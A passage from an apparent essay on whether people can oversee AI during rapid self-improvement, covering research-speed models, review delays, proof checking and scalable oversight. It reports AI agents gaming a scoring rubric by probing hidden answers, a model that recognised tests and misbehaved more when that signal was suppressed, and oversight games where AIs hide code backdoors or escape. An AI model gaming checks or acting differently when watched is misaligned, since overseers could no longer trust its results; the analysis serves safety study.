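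How much the staff influence the battery depends on what they do in step 4. A commenter on Drexler's post estimated this in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer. Picking one proposal out of *N* conveys at most log₂ *N* bits about what people want. That is 3 bits for eight designs and only 32 for four billion, while a serious proposal contains many thousands. The commenter suggested repeated feedback instead, in which the staff say which of two designs is better, get two new ones and continue. Each round can add another bit, so forty rounds could convey more than a single choice among four billion designs. Most of the design comes from the AI either way, but people who ask for changes have much more say in it than people who choose once from a list.

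Step 3 protects the laboratory only if the critics find the flaws and report them. Drexler expects that critics and designers will find it difficult to collude if they have opposing roles, different training and few ways to communicate. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which he published in January 2025, argues that people can use AI smarter than themselves for safety work without having to trust it.

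Even critics who never collude may miss the same flaws. Suppose each of two critics misses 10% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of the flaws get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 10% do and the second critic adds nothing. A laboratory that used copies of one model for every role would probably be closer to the second case, so it matters a lot that the critics are trained differently.

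Another commenter on the open agency post objects that a whole can have goals that its parts lack. Companies and governments consist largely of people in bounded roles, yet the organizations' goals can be extremely hard to change. Drexler acknowledged a related risk in 2015, writing that designing a circuit and planning a strategy lie on the same continuum, so a system could follow his template and still be unacceptably dangerous.

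### Organisations and lone minds

Organisations are also a better guide to the power of a superintelligent AI than a single human being, the more common comparison, because no one can build a jet engine alone. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg call the ability to solve problems with the help of technology "techne". This ability has improved enormously over recorded history, while the intelligence of individuals has changed little. Drexler similarly says that today's superhuman abilities belong to organisations, where specialists learn and work in parallel.

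On this view, an AI cleverer than any person would still have to deal with companies and states that can also do far more than any person. They own the laboratories and factories, and they have long experience managing employees who know more than their managers. Jebari and Lundborg conclude that people should work on strategies for controlling AI instead of assuming that control is impossible.

This is a good answer to stories about one machine in a basement outwitting humanity. It is weaker against thousands of copies of a model that divide up work as a company does, since they would be an organisation too. It also leaves open who holds the power inside a human organisation. If AI systems did nearly all of a company's research, planning and checking, the company might be as powerful as ever, but its techne would mostly belong to the AI. The human staff would still have the legal right to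 decide, like the minister whose officials write all her options.

### Agents that follow instructions

Some people expect superintelligent AI to be an agent but still hope to order things from it. They propose instruction-following AI, whose main aim is to carry out its principals' instructions as they intended them. The principals are the people entitled to give those instructions.

*What Success Might Look Like*, an essay from the blog *Working Through AI*, imagines how this could work. Alice runs a company that owns a superintelligence called SuperMind, and one copy of it, Bob, is her assistant. She can't follow the company's research, so Bob works through it overnight and builds models and demonstrations for her. He tests these on Charlie, a human who liaises with the AIs, and AIs from another company check his work. In the morning Alice sees what each department is doing, described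 by its effects on people and the decisions she has to make. For example, one team is building a data centre under a mountain range. Alice knows what a data centre is for, even though the equipment is unlike anything from 2025.

In the essay, Alice is like a consumer, who can often tell that a product doesn't work without knowing how it was made. When that isn't enough, she and Bob have to break the problem down until she can deal with the parts that affect people. An international body led by people sets laws, such as a ban on making dangerous pathogens, and SuperMind follows instructions only within those laws.

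SuperMind's makers could instead have tried to give it the right values once and for all. The essay argues against this because human values are vague and keep changing, and because people need to be able to correct their mistakes. If people later found values good enough to make permanent, they could still adopt them.

A plan can also combine tools with instruction-following agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* describes tool AIs as probable components of an AI that follows instructions and that people can debug. It warns that anyone able to build such an AI could probably use the same methods to build a misaligned agent.

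Alice has to trust her AI more than Drexler's laboratory does. The laboratory relies on separate roles, fixed budgets and rival critics to limit what a bad component can do. Alice has some of these protections, but she also needs most of SuperMind's copies to want to follow instructions, and the essay assumes that people have solved the technical problem of making them want to. In the essay, Charlie could never catch an AI that meant to deceive him, so other AIs have to catch it. Alice also has to keep making an effort. If she stopped, the AIs would still do everything well for a long time, but if everyone in her position stopped, the system would eventually fail.

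## How fast decisions would come, and how much of the work people could follow

Alice, the head of the imagined company that owns SuperMind, gets a report each morning on what her AIs did overnight. She can keep up as long as one night's work leaves her no more decisions than she can think through in a day. Whether people could keep up in a real intelligence explosion would depend on how fast the research moved and how much of it they could read.

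### When progress speeds up and when it fades

People who study intelligence explosions have borrowed a model that economists use for research in general. Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which the software improves. The exponent λ measures how much adding labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

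Once AI does all the research, better software means more labour, because a laboratory can run more AI researchers on the same chips. Chan and colleagues assume that labour grows in proportion to A, which makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. If r is below 1, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the growth in labour, and the growth rate of A falls. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and the growth rate stays constant. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises.

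The table shows how long successive doublings of software quality would take if β were about 1 and the first doubling took 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the doubling time for training efficiency.

| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 months | 7.8 months | 13.6 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 16 days |

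Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI research and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. On average λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take about 17 months. By then software would be improving more than ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

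These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so the first two include values at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which is a rough proxy. Computing power also grew quickly in the years they studied, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may be due to more chips. On the other hand, most estimates of r leave out the large improvements made after a model's main training.

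The average λ of 1.40 also looks high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although researchers working at the same time usually duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. But the calculation starts from today's pace, and full automation might begin with a jump in pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems.

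### What could slow it down

Chan and colleagues list four frictions: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that simply take time. The model covers only diminishing returns.

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow that much, because small ones often predict how large models will behave, but the benefits of some ideas appear only at large scale. Data is less of a problem for AI research than for most fields, because an AI can change training code, run it and see whether the result improved, while an experiment in biology may take months.

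Even a few hard-to-automate tasks limit how much automation can speed up research. In the ten-day round of research described earlier, one day went to a human decision. Even if the other nine days' work became instant, the round would be only ten times faster. Chan and colleagues think that fast enough automation might overcome such bottlenecks, but they found no data on which tasks would remain difficult. In this example the bottleneck is the human decision, so a company that removed it would give up that human control.

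Training is the main slow process, since a run for a leading model can take three months or more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats training time and limited computing power as the two major obstacles, and says researchers could plausibly get around both. More efficient methods would shorten training runs and reduce the computing power that experiments need.

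Sceptics think the frictions have held back self-improvement all along. El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the gains from attempts at self-improvement were modest and levelled off after a cycle or two, and that people invented every major advance of 2023 to 2025. He also points out that annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

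The rising costs are a difficulty for anyone who expects software to improve itself without more chips. The MMLU figures are much weaker evidence, because scores can't exceed 100% and gains must shrink as models get close to it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined. It attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented reasoning models, so this acceleration does not show that AI was speeding up its own development, though evidence of that came later in the year.

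### The pace in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to work inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

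Outsiders can check only part of this, because very few people can examine some of the best evidence about the frictions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the redactions cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

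Doubling the pace probably took far more than twice the labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her estimate goes like this:

1. AI capability depends on both software ideas and the computing power used for training. To double overall progress through software alone, ideas would have to advance more than twice as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI, she puts the figure at two to three times.
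2. Finding ideas takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
3. Several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas, which brings the figure to around ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra says each researcher seems to live through ten days for every day outside.

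An average λ of 1.40 implies that ten times the labour would make software improve 25 times as fast, while Cotra's assumptions imply only about three times as fast. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the simple model ignores computing power. With λ at 0.5 and β unchanged, r would be about 0.5, and an explosion driven by software alone would fade. But laboratories keep buying chips, and Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound extremely quickly. If it does, she writes, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year.

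The pace of AI progress has already surprised people once. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Chan and colleagues cite figures showing that AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work on its own in March 2026, with only broad human supervision, and 26% by August.

### The time between one AI and the next

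In the growth model, taken literally, AI software becomes infinitely good after about nineteen months, because each doubling takes 76% as long as the last and infinitely many doublings fit into that time. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous, when it actually comes in steps, as one AI helps build the next. Ord calls the length of each step the generation time.

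If each generation of AI takes some minimum time to develop, only a limited number can fit into a year. Each adds a finite improvement, so capability can never become infinite, however large the improvements get. Progress can still accelerate a great deal. Ord considers it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the research and shortened each generation, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once generations could get no shorter, and eventually level off.

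The generation time determines how often people have to decide whether to approve a successor. If progress were ten times as fast as today and a generation still took three months, they would face four decisions a year, and each new AI would be 2.5 years ahead of the last at today's pace of progress. If generations shrank to nine days, each step would equal three months of progress today, but people would face about forty decisions a year. Small steps are easier to judge, because the staff can compare each AI with one they already know. Longer generations would give them more time for each judgement, but Ord warns that large steps remove the chance to learn from systems of intermediate power.

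Ord recommends tracking generation times, and suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report them. A speed-up over a limited period, such as the one METR found, cannot show whether an explosion will follow.

### What happens during a six-week review

Suppose a laboratory spends six weeks reviewing each new model before putting it to work. A year of progress here means what AI gains in a year at today's pace. During the review, AI would make about 0.12 years of progress at today's pace and about 1.2 years at ten times that pace. The table shows the same calculation for some other delays.

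| What takes the time | Calendar time | Progress at today's pace | Progress at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a new model | 6 weeks | 0.12 years | 1.2 years |
| METR's work inside Anthropic | 11 weeks | 0.21 years | 2.1 years |
| A large training run | 3 months | 0.25 years | 2.5 years |

If research continues during the review, the laboratory approves a model that is already out of date by more than a year of progress at today's pace of research. Its staff may be tempted to switch to a newer model that nobody has reviewed. If research stops for the review, the laboratory loses ten times as much progress as it would today. To keep that loss to 0.12 years of progress at today's pace, the staff would have to finish in about four days. They could run automated tests in that time, but not observe the model over a month of ordinary use.

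Outside reviewers may be even slower. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July but appeared sixteen weeks later, on 5 November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in July. If progress were ten times faster than today, a warning sixteen weeks late would come after about three years' worth of progress at today's pace.

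### How much people could read

A review is also limited by how much the reviewers can take in. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) compares what AI agents doing research might write with what people could read. A leading model on recent chips can produce about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text, typically about three-quarters of an English word each) a second. Ten thousand agents would produce ten million tokens a second, or about a trillion (10¹²) a day. A person who reads 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week reads 600,000 words a week. A thousand such readers would average a little under a hundred million (10⁸) words a day, which is barely enough to keep up with one agent and about one word in ten thousand of what all the agents write.

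Lermen's numbers are rough, and agents sometimes sit idle while an experiment runs. But the numbers are plausible, since Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day.

Lermen expects the gap to grow from ten-thousandfold to about a millionfold in four years, assuming that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a lower growth rate for the computing power available to run AI, very roughly 2.5-fold a year, which would widen the gap to about 400,000-fold after four years. Either way, people could read only a tiny fraction of the output.

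People would have little reason to read the full record of the AIs' work, because reading it could take longer than doing the task. On one set of research tasks, AI agents produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. That is about 375,000 words, which would take a person three working days to read.

Chief executives don't read everything their staff write either. If a company's 10,000 employees each write 3,000 words a day, an executive who reads for an hour sees about one word in 2,000. She can still run the company, because she learns how it is doing from customers, auditors and the bank balance as well as from staff reports. She can ask for details about anything that worries her, and she can usually reverse a bad decision. She also reads selectively, giving a merger contract far more attention than an order for office chairs.

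Her staff can learn a lot about common faults by reading random samples, but they could miss a rare fault for weeks. If the agents' trillion tokens a day make up two million tasks of 500,000 tokens each, the thousand readers could read about 230 tasks a day. If one task in fifty contained a fault that they could recognise, they would have a 99% chance of finding at least one on the first day. If only one in ten thousand did, the agents would produce 200 faulty tasks a day, but the readers would have only about a 2% chance of seeing one that day. Their chance would be about even after a month, during which AI working at ten times today's pace would make most of a year's progress.

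Sampling works for problems that are frequent, or that do little harm before somebody finds them. It is a poor defence against a single change to a successor's training that affects everything the successor does later. People would do better to read every proposed change of that kind and sample the rest, but they would need a reliable way to tell which changes matter. An agent might label a harmful change as routine, or might not realise that it was harmful.

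Summaries have a similar weakness, because they leave out whatever their writer considers unimportant. At the nuclear plant that replaced its switchgear, the description of the new parts was correct but left out the timing, which was what mattered. A summary is enough when the reader knows what to ask about and can check the answer some other way. It fails when neither the writer nor the reader thought to look for the important fact, or when the writer wants to hide it. AI systems could read everything and write the summaries, but people would then need reasons to trust those systems.

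Success can make people less careful too. Lermen expects reviewers to stop double-checking after the first few rounds of work turn out well, as people often do with other automated systems. A laboratory could have enough reviewers and still approve work that nobody had thought about.

### A century in a decade

An explosion in AI would probably speed up other technologies as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by compressing all the developments of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. On that timeline, scientists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four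 hours would probably have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version of the experiment because people wouldn't also think and talk ten times faster. If they did, history would just play out sooner. In the second version, technology advances at its usual speed, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help people use that time well, but someone would still have to understand the advice and decide whether to follow it.

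Some institutions could move much faster than they do now. A legislature can pass an emergency law in a day, and a judge can issue an order overnight. Their usual schedules are partly a matter of custom, and AI could do much of the preparation.

Other institutions are slow because they have to wait for something. Voters judge a government by what happens during its term. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a four-year term would contain forty years of change, and a scientist who spent five years on a doctorate would graduate into a field that had advanced by fifty. Rival countries learn whether to trust each other by watching how agreements work out. Societies need enough time between mistakes to notice what went wrong and learn from it.

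MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest advances in fields that rely on reasoning and simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower ones where research needs lengthy experiments, as in drug development. A new vaccine would still need trials in volunteers, which would give regulators some time to think, but a successor AI could start work the day its training finished unless people delayed it.

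## Checking a technology that no person could have designed

A thousand people could read only about one word in ten thousand of what a large group of AI researchers might write. They may not need to read more if they can check the finished product, because checking is often much easier than making. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051. Checking that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication, and the checker doesn't need to know how anyone found the answer. If checking a technology were like this, people could safely accept designs far beyond their own abilities.

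Checking the multiplication works well for three reasons. The specification is complete, so any answer that meets it is what the person wanted. The test takes little effort. A wrong answer shows up immediately, whereas a week-long test would miss a fault that takes ten years to appear. Few technologies have all three advantages.

It can also be easy to check that something exists but hard to check that it doesn't. The 3SUM problem is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Anyone can check a proposed answer with two additions. But the obvious way to confirm that a list of 1,000 numbers contains no such triple is to try all 166 million triples. Cleverer methods need far fewer steps, but still many more than two. Much of what people want to know about a technology is that something is absent, for example that a program never crashes or that a drug has no serious side effects.

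### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof can cover every case at once. A proof checker, such as the widely used Lean or Rocq, is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Its core is small enough for experts to inspect closely, and it applies the same rules whether the proof came from a student or a superintelligence. People who trust the checker don't have to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

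People still have to read the statement that the proof establishes. Suppose someone orders a program that sorts a list of names, and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker would accept a proof that it does. The customer also needed to say that the output must contain exactly the names that went in.

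3SUM itself became a case of this kind in October 2026. The standard method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent. There was a similar hypothesis about finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, where the standard method takes about n³ steps. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces notes from two years earlier, in which the blogger wrote that both hypotheses were widely believed and agreed with them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, disproved both with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. Anthropic's Claude had discovered the central idea.

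Nobody could have confirmed this by timing the algorithm. Even for a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% below n², and the algorithm's enormous fixed overhead would far outweigh the time saved. Expert opinion favoured the wrong answer. Only a proof could settle the matter, and once the paper was complete, an Anthropic model wrote a version of its main results that passed Lean's checks. A sceptic can now concentrate on whether the formal definitions of a list, a step and a running time are right.

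### Getting the understanding back

A proof checker confirms that a result is true without showing people why. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that understanding a result means making it "fit in your brain", so that you could work it out again from its central idea. People who understand a subject can also spot errors without a check written in advance. If someone told Buzzard that 131 × 137 is four million, he would know without calculating that this was wrong, because the product of two odd numbers is always odd.

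People did come to understand the 3SUM algorithm, although nobody had ordered it. An Anthropic employee was using an internal model to study open problems in cryptography. The model's task was to verify and improve some constructions whose security depended on a related problem being hard. Instead, it found a fast way to solve that problem, in a session of 16 million tokens with no human input. One person would need about 20 weeks to read that much. Anthropic gave the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September, and their paper came out the following month.

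The two authors worked on the result, not on the record of how the model had reached it. They replaced one part with known links between problems, extended the method, and rewrote it so that non-experts could follow. The main idea is fairly simple. A method from 1982 multiplies two large tables of numbers by splitting the job into a tree of smaller jobs. When people need only some entries of the answer, the new algorithm skips every branch that doesn't contribute to them, and the difficult part is proving that it skips enough branches.

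They also had slightly faster algorithms, generated with Claude's help, but left them out because those were much more complicated. They gave up a little performance for a design that people could follow, and others soon built on it. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different algorithm for 3SUM and extended the approach to sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of entries, which the first paper could not do. People had full design authority here because they understood the AI's design well enough to change it.

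The case probably makes the task look easier than it usually would be. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had earlier tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed, so the AI's idea was close to their own. Later in October, an internal Claude model refuted another famous assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how long it takes to solve a type of logical puzzle called 3-SAT. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also comes with a Lean proof, but the site that hosts it labels the text as primarily AI-generated and lists the level of human understanding as "some parts". Mathematicians could use the theorem immediately, but they did not yet understand the method well enough to adapt it to a new problem.

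### Proofs about software

The same technique can protect people from faulty programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that many other programs reuse), a kind of work that used to take experts years.

Each proof began with an existing fuzz test, which runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs to find crashes. Claude turned the test into a formal statement about every possible input up to a size limit, then proved it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points to the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of chip running Linux. Within those limits, the programs will exit normally without crashing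 or misusing memory. OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed.

The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). At ten words a line, one full-time reader would need about 58 years to read them. Nobody has to, because the proof checker checks them. People still need to read the 239 statements and judge whether the model of the chip and of Linux matches the real chip and the real Linux.

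A program can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing. A login library might accept an expired password, for example. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, meaning that the software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. They rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. A proof could rule them out if somebody wrote the rules down, and people have already done this for some software. OpenNET mentions a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows its published standard.

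*The proof is in the spec*, by Tolmach and Klaus (2026) of the verification firm Runtime Verification, argues that now that proofs are easy to produce, the bottleneck is writing specifications and choosing assumptions. When AI does everything, including writing the specification, the process can find many real bugs but does not yet show that the code is correct. The checker would accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement, so a person needs to read at least that statement carefully, and may still not know whether it was the right thing to ask for.

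### Drugs and materials

A laboratory cannot prove that a drug works, because nobody has a complete mathematical model of a patient. It has to give the drug to people and wait for the results.

The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring, and in 2025 it published encouraging results from a Phase 2a trial. Trials at that stage are small, and a drug normally has to succeed in a much larger Phase 3 trial before regulators approve it.

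AI can shorten the search for a drug to treat lung scarring, but the disease worsens over months and years, so investigators must still wait to find out whether patients on the drug do better than those not taking it. They need many patients because the disease progresses faster in some people than in others, and they need even more to detect rare side effects. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, investigators can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000.

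AI could speed up a clinical trial's paperwork, recruitment and analysis. It might also simulate patients, but regulators would want evidence that the simulation's predictions match real trials before they let it replace one. They would have the least evidence for a drug that worked in an entirely new way.

Materials raise the same problem in a milder form. Engineers can test a design faster if they understand it. For example, charging and discharging a battery 3,000 times takes 250 days at two hours per cycle, but engineers can save time by heating the cells. If a battery ages twice as fast for every 10 °C, then heating it by 30 °C makes it age eight times as fast, and a fifteen-month test can stand in for ten years of use. This works only if heat speeds up the same process that would wear the battery out in normal use. Engineers know whether it does for familiar chemistries. If only the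 AI understood the chemistry, they would have to trust its claim that the heated test is valid or wait the ten years.

Tests can also miss harms that nobody thought to look for. Around 1930, chlorofluorocarbons seemed ideal for refrigerators because they neither burned nor poisoned people. They met their specification for more than forty years, but it did not cover effects on the upper atmosphere, and in 1974 chemists warned that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer.

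### Why nobody can fully specify a new AI

A laboratory can write part of the specification for a successor, such as how well it must code and how much it may cost to run. Capability research has clear measures, and a model can't fake the ability to solve a problem. Lermen contrasts this with the properties people want from an aligned AI, such as not deceiving them, not seeking power and accepting correction, which are hard to define and score.

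Suppose the staff specify that the successor must do what people ask, as they mean it. A complete specification would have to cover what people would mean in every situation the AI might meet, including situations its own inventions will create. Some of the gaps are questions nobody has settled. Lermen's examples include what an AI should do in an emergency when two people entitled to instruct it want different things. A company could decide some of these questions itself, but it can't list them all in advance.

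Testing can help, and in one way an AI is much easier to test than a drug, because a laboratory can run thousands of copies at once. Three million tests without a failure would give about 95% confidence that the AI fails less than once in a million tasks. At that rate, agents that completed two million tasks a day would still fail about twice a day. The staff would also need a way to judge three million answers, and the test tasks would have to resemble the real ones.

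Unlike a battery, an AI may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Lermen cites results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. Researchers who examined its internal activity found signs that it recognised a test in 29% of transcripts, although its output mentioned this in only about 1%. When they suppressed the internal signal, the model misbehaved modestly more often. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence about ordinary use than they look, and they would be weaker still for a successor that hid its faults on purpose.

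### Judges who are weaker than what they judge

Without a full specification, somebody has to judge an AI's work case by case, and the judges may know much less than the AI does. Methods that would let them judge the work anyway are called scalable oversight.

One approach is decomposition, in which people split a question they can't answer into smaller ones they can. A reviewer who can't assess a reactor's safety case as a whole might be able to check each of 1,000 claims in it. But the checks have to be very reliable. If each has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 1,000 are right is only about 37%. Some faults also aren't in any single part. The danger from the nuclear plant's booster pumps, for example, came from the way two systems interacted.

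In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an equally able opponent is looking for its weak points. Debate can also reduce the checking that decomposition requires. Suppose the 1,000 claims form a tree, with ten main claims that each rest on ten others, which each rest on ten more. At each level, the debaters can point to the branch they disagree about, so the judge needs to read only about 30 claims. Debate fails if both debaters miss the same flaw or cooperate to deceive the judge.

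Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how weaker AI systems fare against stronger ones in four games. They call the overseer the Guard and the AI it oversees the Houdini. They rated both on the Elo scale used in chess, where a Guard with rating G beats a Houdini with rating H with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard whose rating in a game is 400 points below its opponent's therefore wins one time in eleven. But a model's rating in a particular game need not rise in step with its general ability. Engels and colleagues estimated how closely the two were linked, then calculated how often oversight would succeed against an AI 400 points ahead of the Guard in general ability:

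| Game | The Guard's job | What greater general ability does | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two AIs argue | Helps the judge, but hardly helps the debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group of six | Helps both sides, the Guards more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another AI hid in a program | Helps the attacker more | 10.0% |
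| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a five-month simulation | Helps the Guard, but hardly helps the escaping AI | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, but that rate is close to the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin, with no oversight. Success rates in the other games are low and fall further as the gap grows.

The games are crude, however. The Houdinis were ordinary models instructed to cheat, and the faults they hid in code were often obvious to people. More capable models were more likely to write faults that worked, but they were no better at hiding them. In the wargames, general ability made little difference to how well the escaping AI did, so the 9.4% probably depends more on the rules than on the gap in ability between the players. The results suggest that the type of oversight matters a great deal, since greater ability helped the overseer more in some games and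 the attacker more in others.

The estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of four steps works 90% of the time, all four work only 66% of the time.

Engels and colleagues also consider what happens when a laboratory repeats the process for one new AI after another. If each round has a probability f of failing for good, and a new round comes every τ months, the chance of still being in control after t months is (1 − f)^(t/τ). With a 10% risk per round and a new AI every three months, this chance falls to one half in about 20 months. With a new AI every nine days, it falls to one half in about two months. Shorter rounds bring smaller changes, which should be easier to judge, but the laboratory would have to cut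 the risk per round about tenfold, to 1%, to get back to 20 months.

### Weak teachers and strong students

People could also try to train a strong AI so that it learns what they want from imperfect teaching. To study this, researchers let a weak model stand in for the people and use it to teach a stronger one. They measure success by how much of the performance gap the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

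The best possible score is the one the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the student's best possible score were 80%, a student that scored 70% would have recovered half the gap.

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents did research on this problem. The experiment used two small models and the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

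The agents worked for about 800 hours between them, compared with 112 for two people working eight-hour days. Still, this was a real research problem, and the authors had expected some of the ideas that worked to fail. The experiment also supports the view that checking is easier than making. The authors say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them.

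It is less clear how widely the solutions apply. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on coding, neither of which the agents had used to develop it. The second-best method did well on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model, performance rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They tested only that method, with a simple form of scoring, so a better attempt might succeed.

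The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Others worked out the hidden answers by changing a single prediction and seeing whether the score went up. The researchers tried to close such loopholes, but the agents found new ones. The researchers caught these tricks and threw out the results, but they were checking the work of only nine agents on a small problem.

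As Anthropic acknowledges, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. They could score the work because they already had the correct answers and hid them from the agents. People overseeing an AI much more capable than themselves would have no answer key. In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and flattery. This comes closer to what people want from a successor, but a benchmark is still a partial specification that people wrote in advance. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

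Wen and colleagues expect that if laboratories reward agents only for results, the agents will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify. They suggest also training the agents to make their work easy to follow, which could reduce performance somewhat. Alman and Vassilevska Williams made a similar trade-off when they left out faster algorithms to keep their paper readable.

### Which orders people could check

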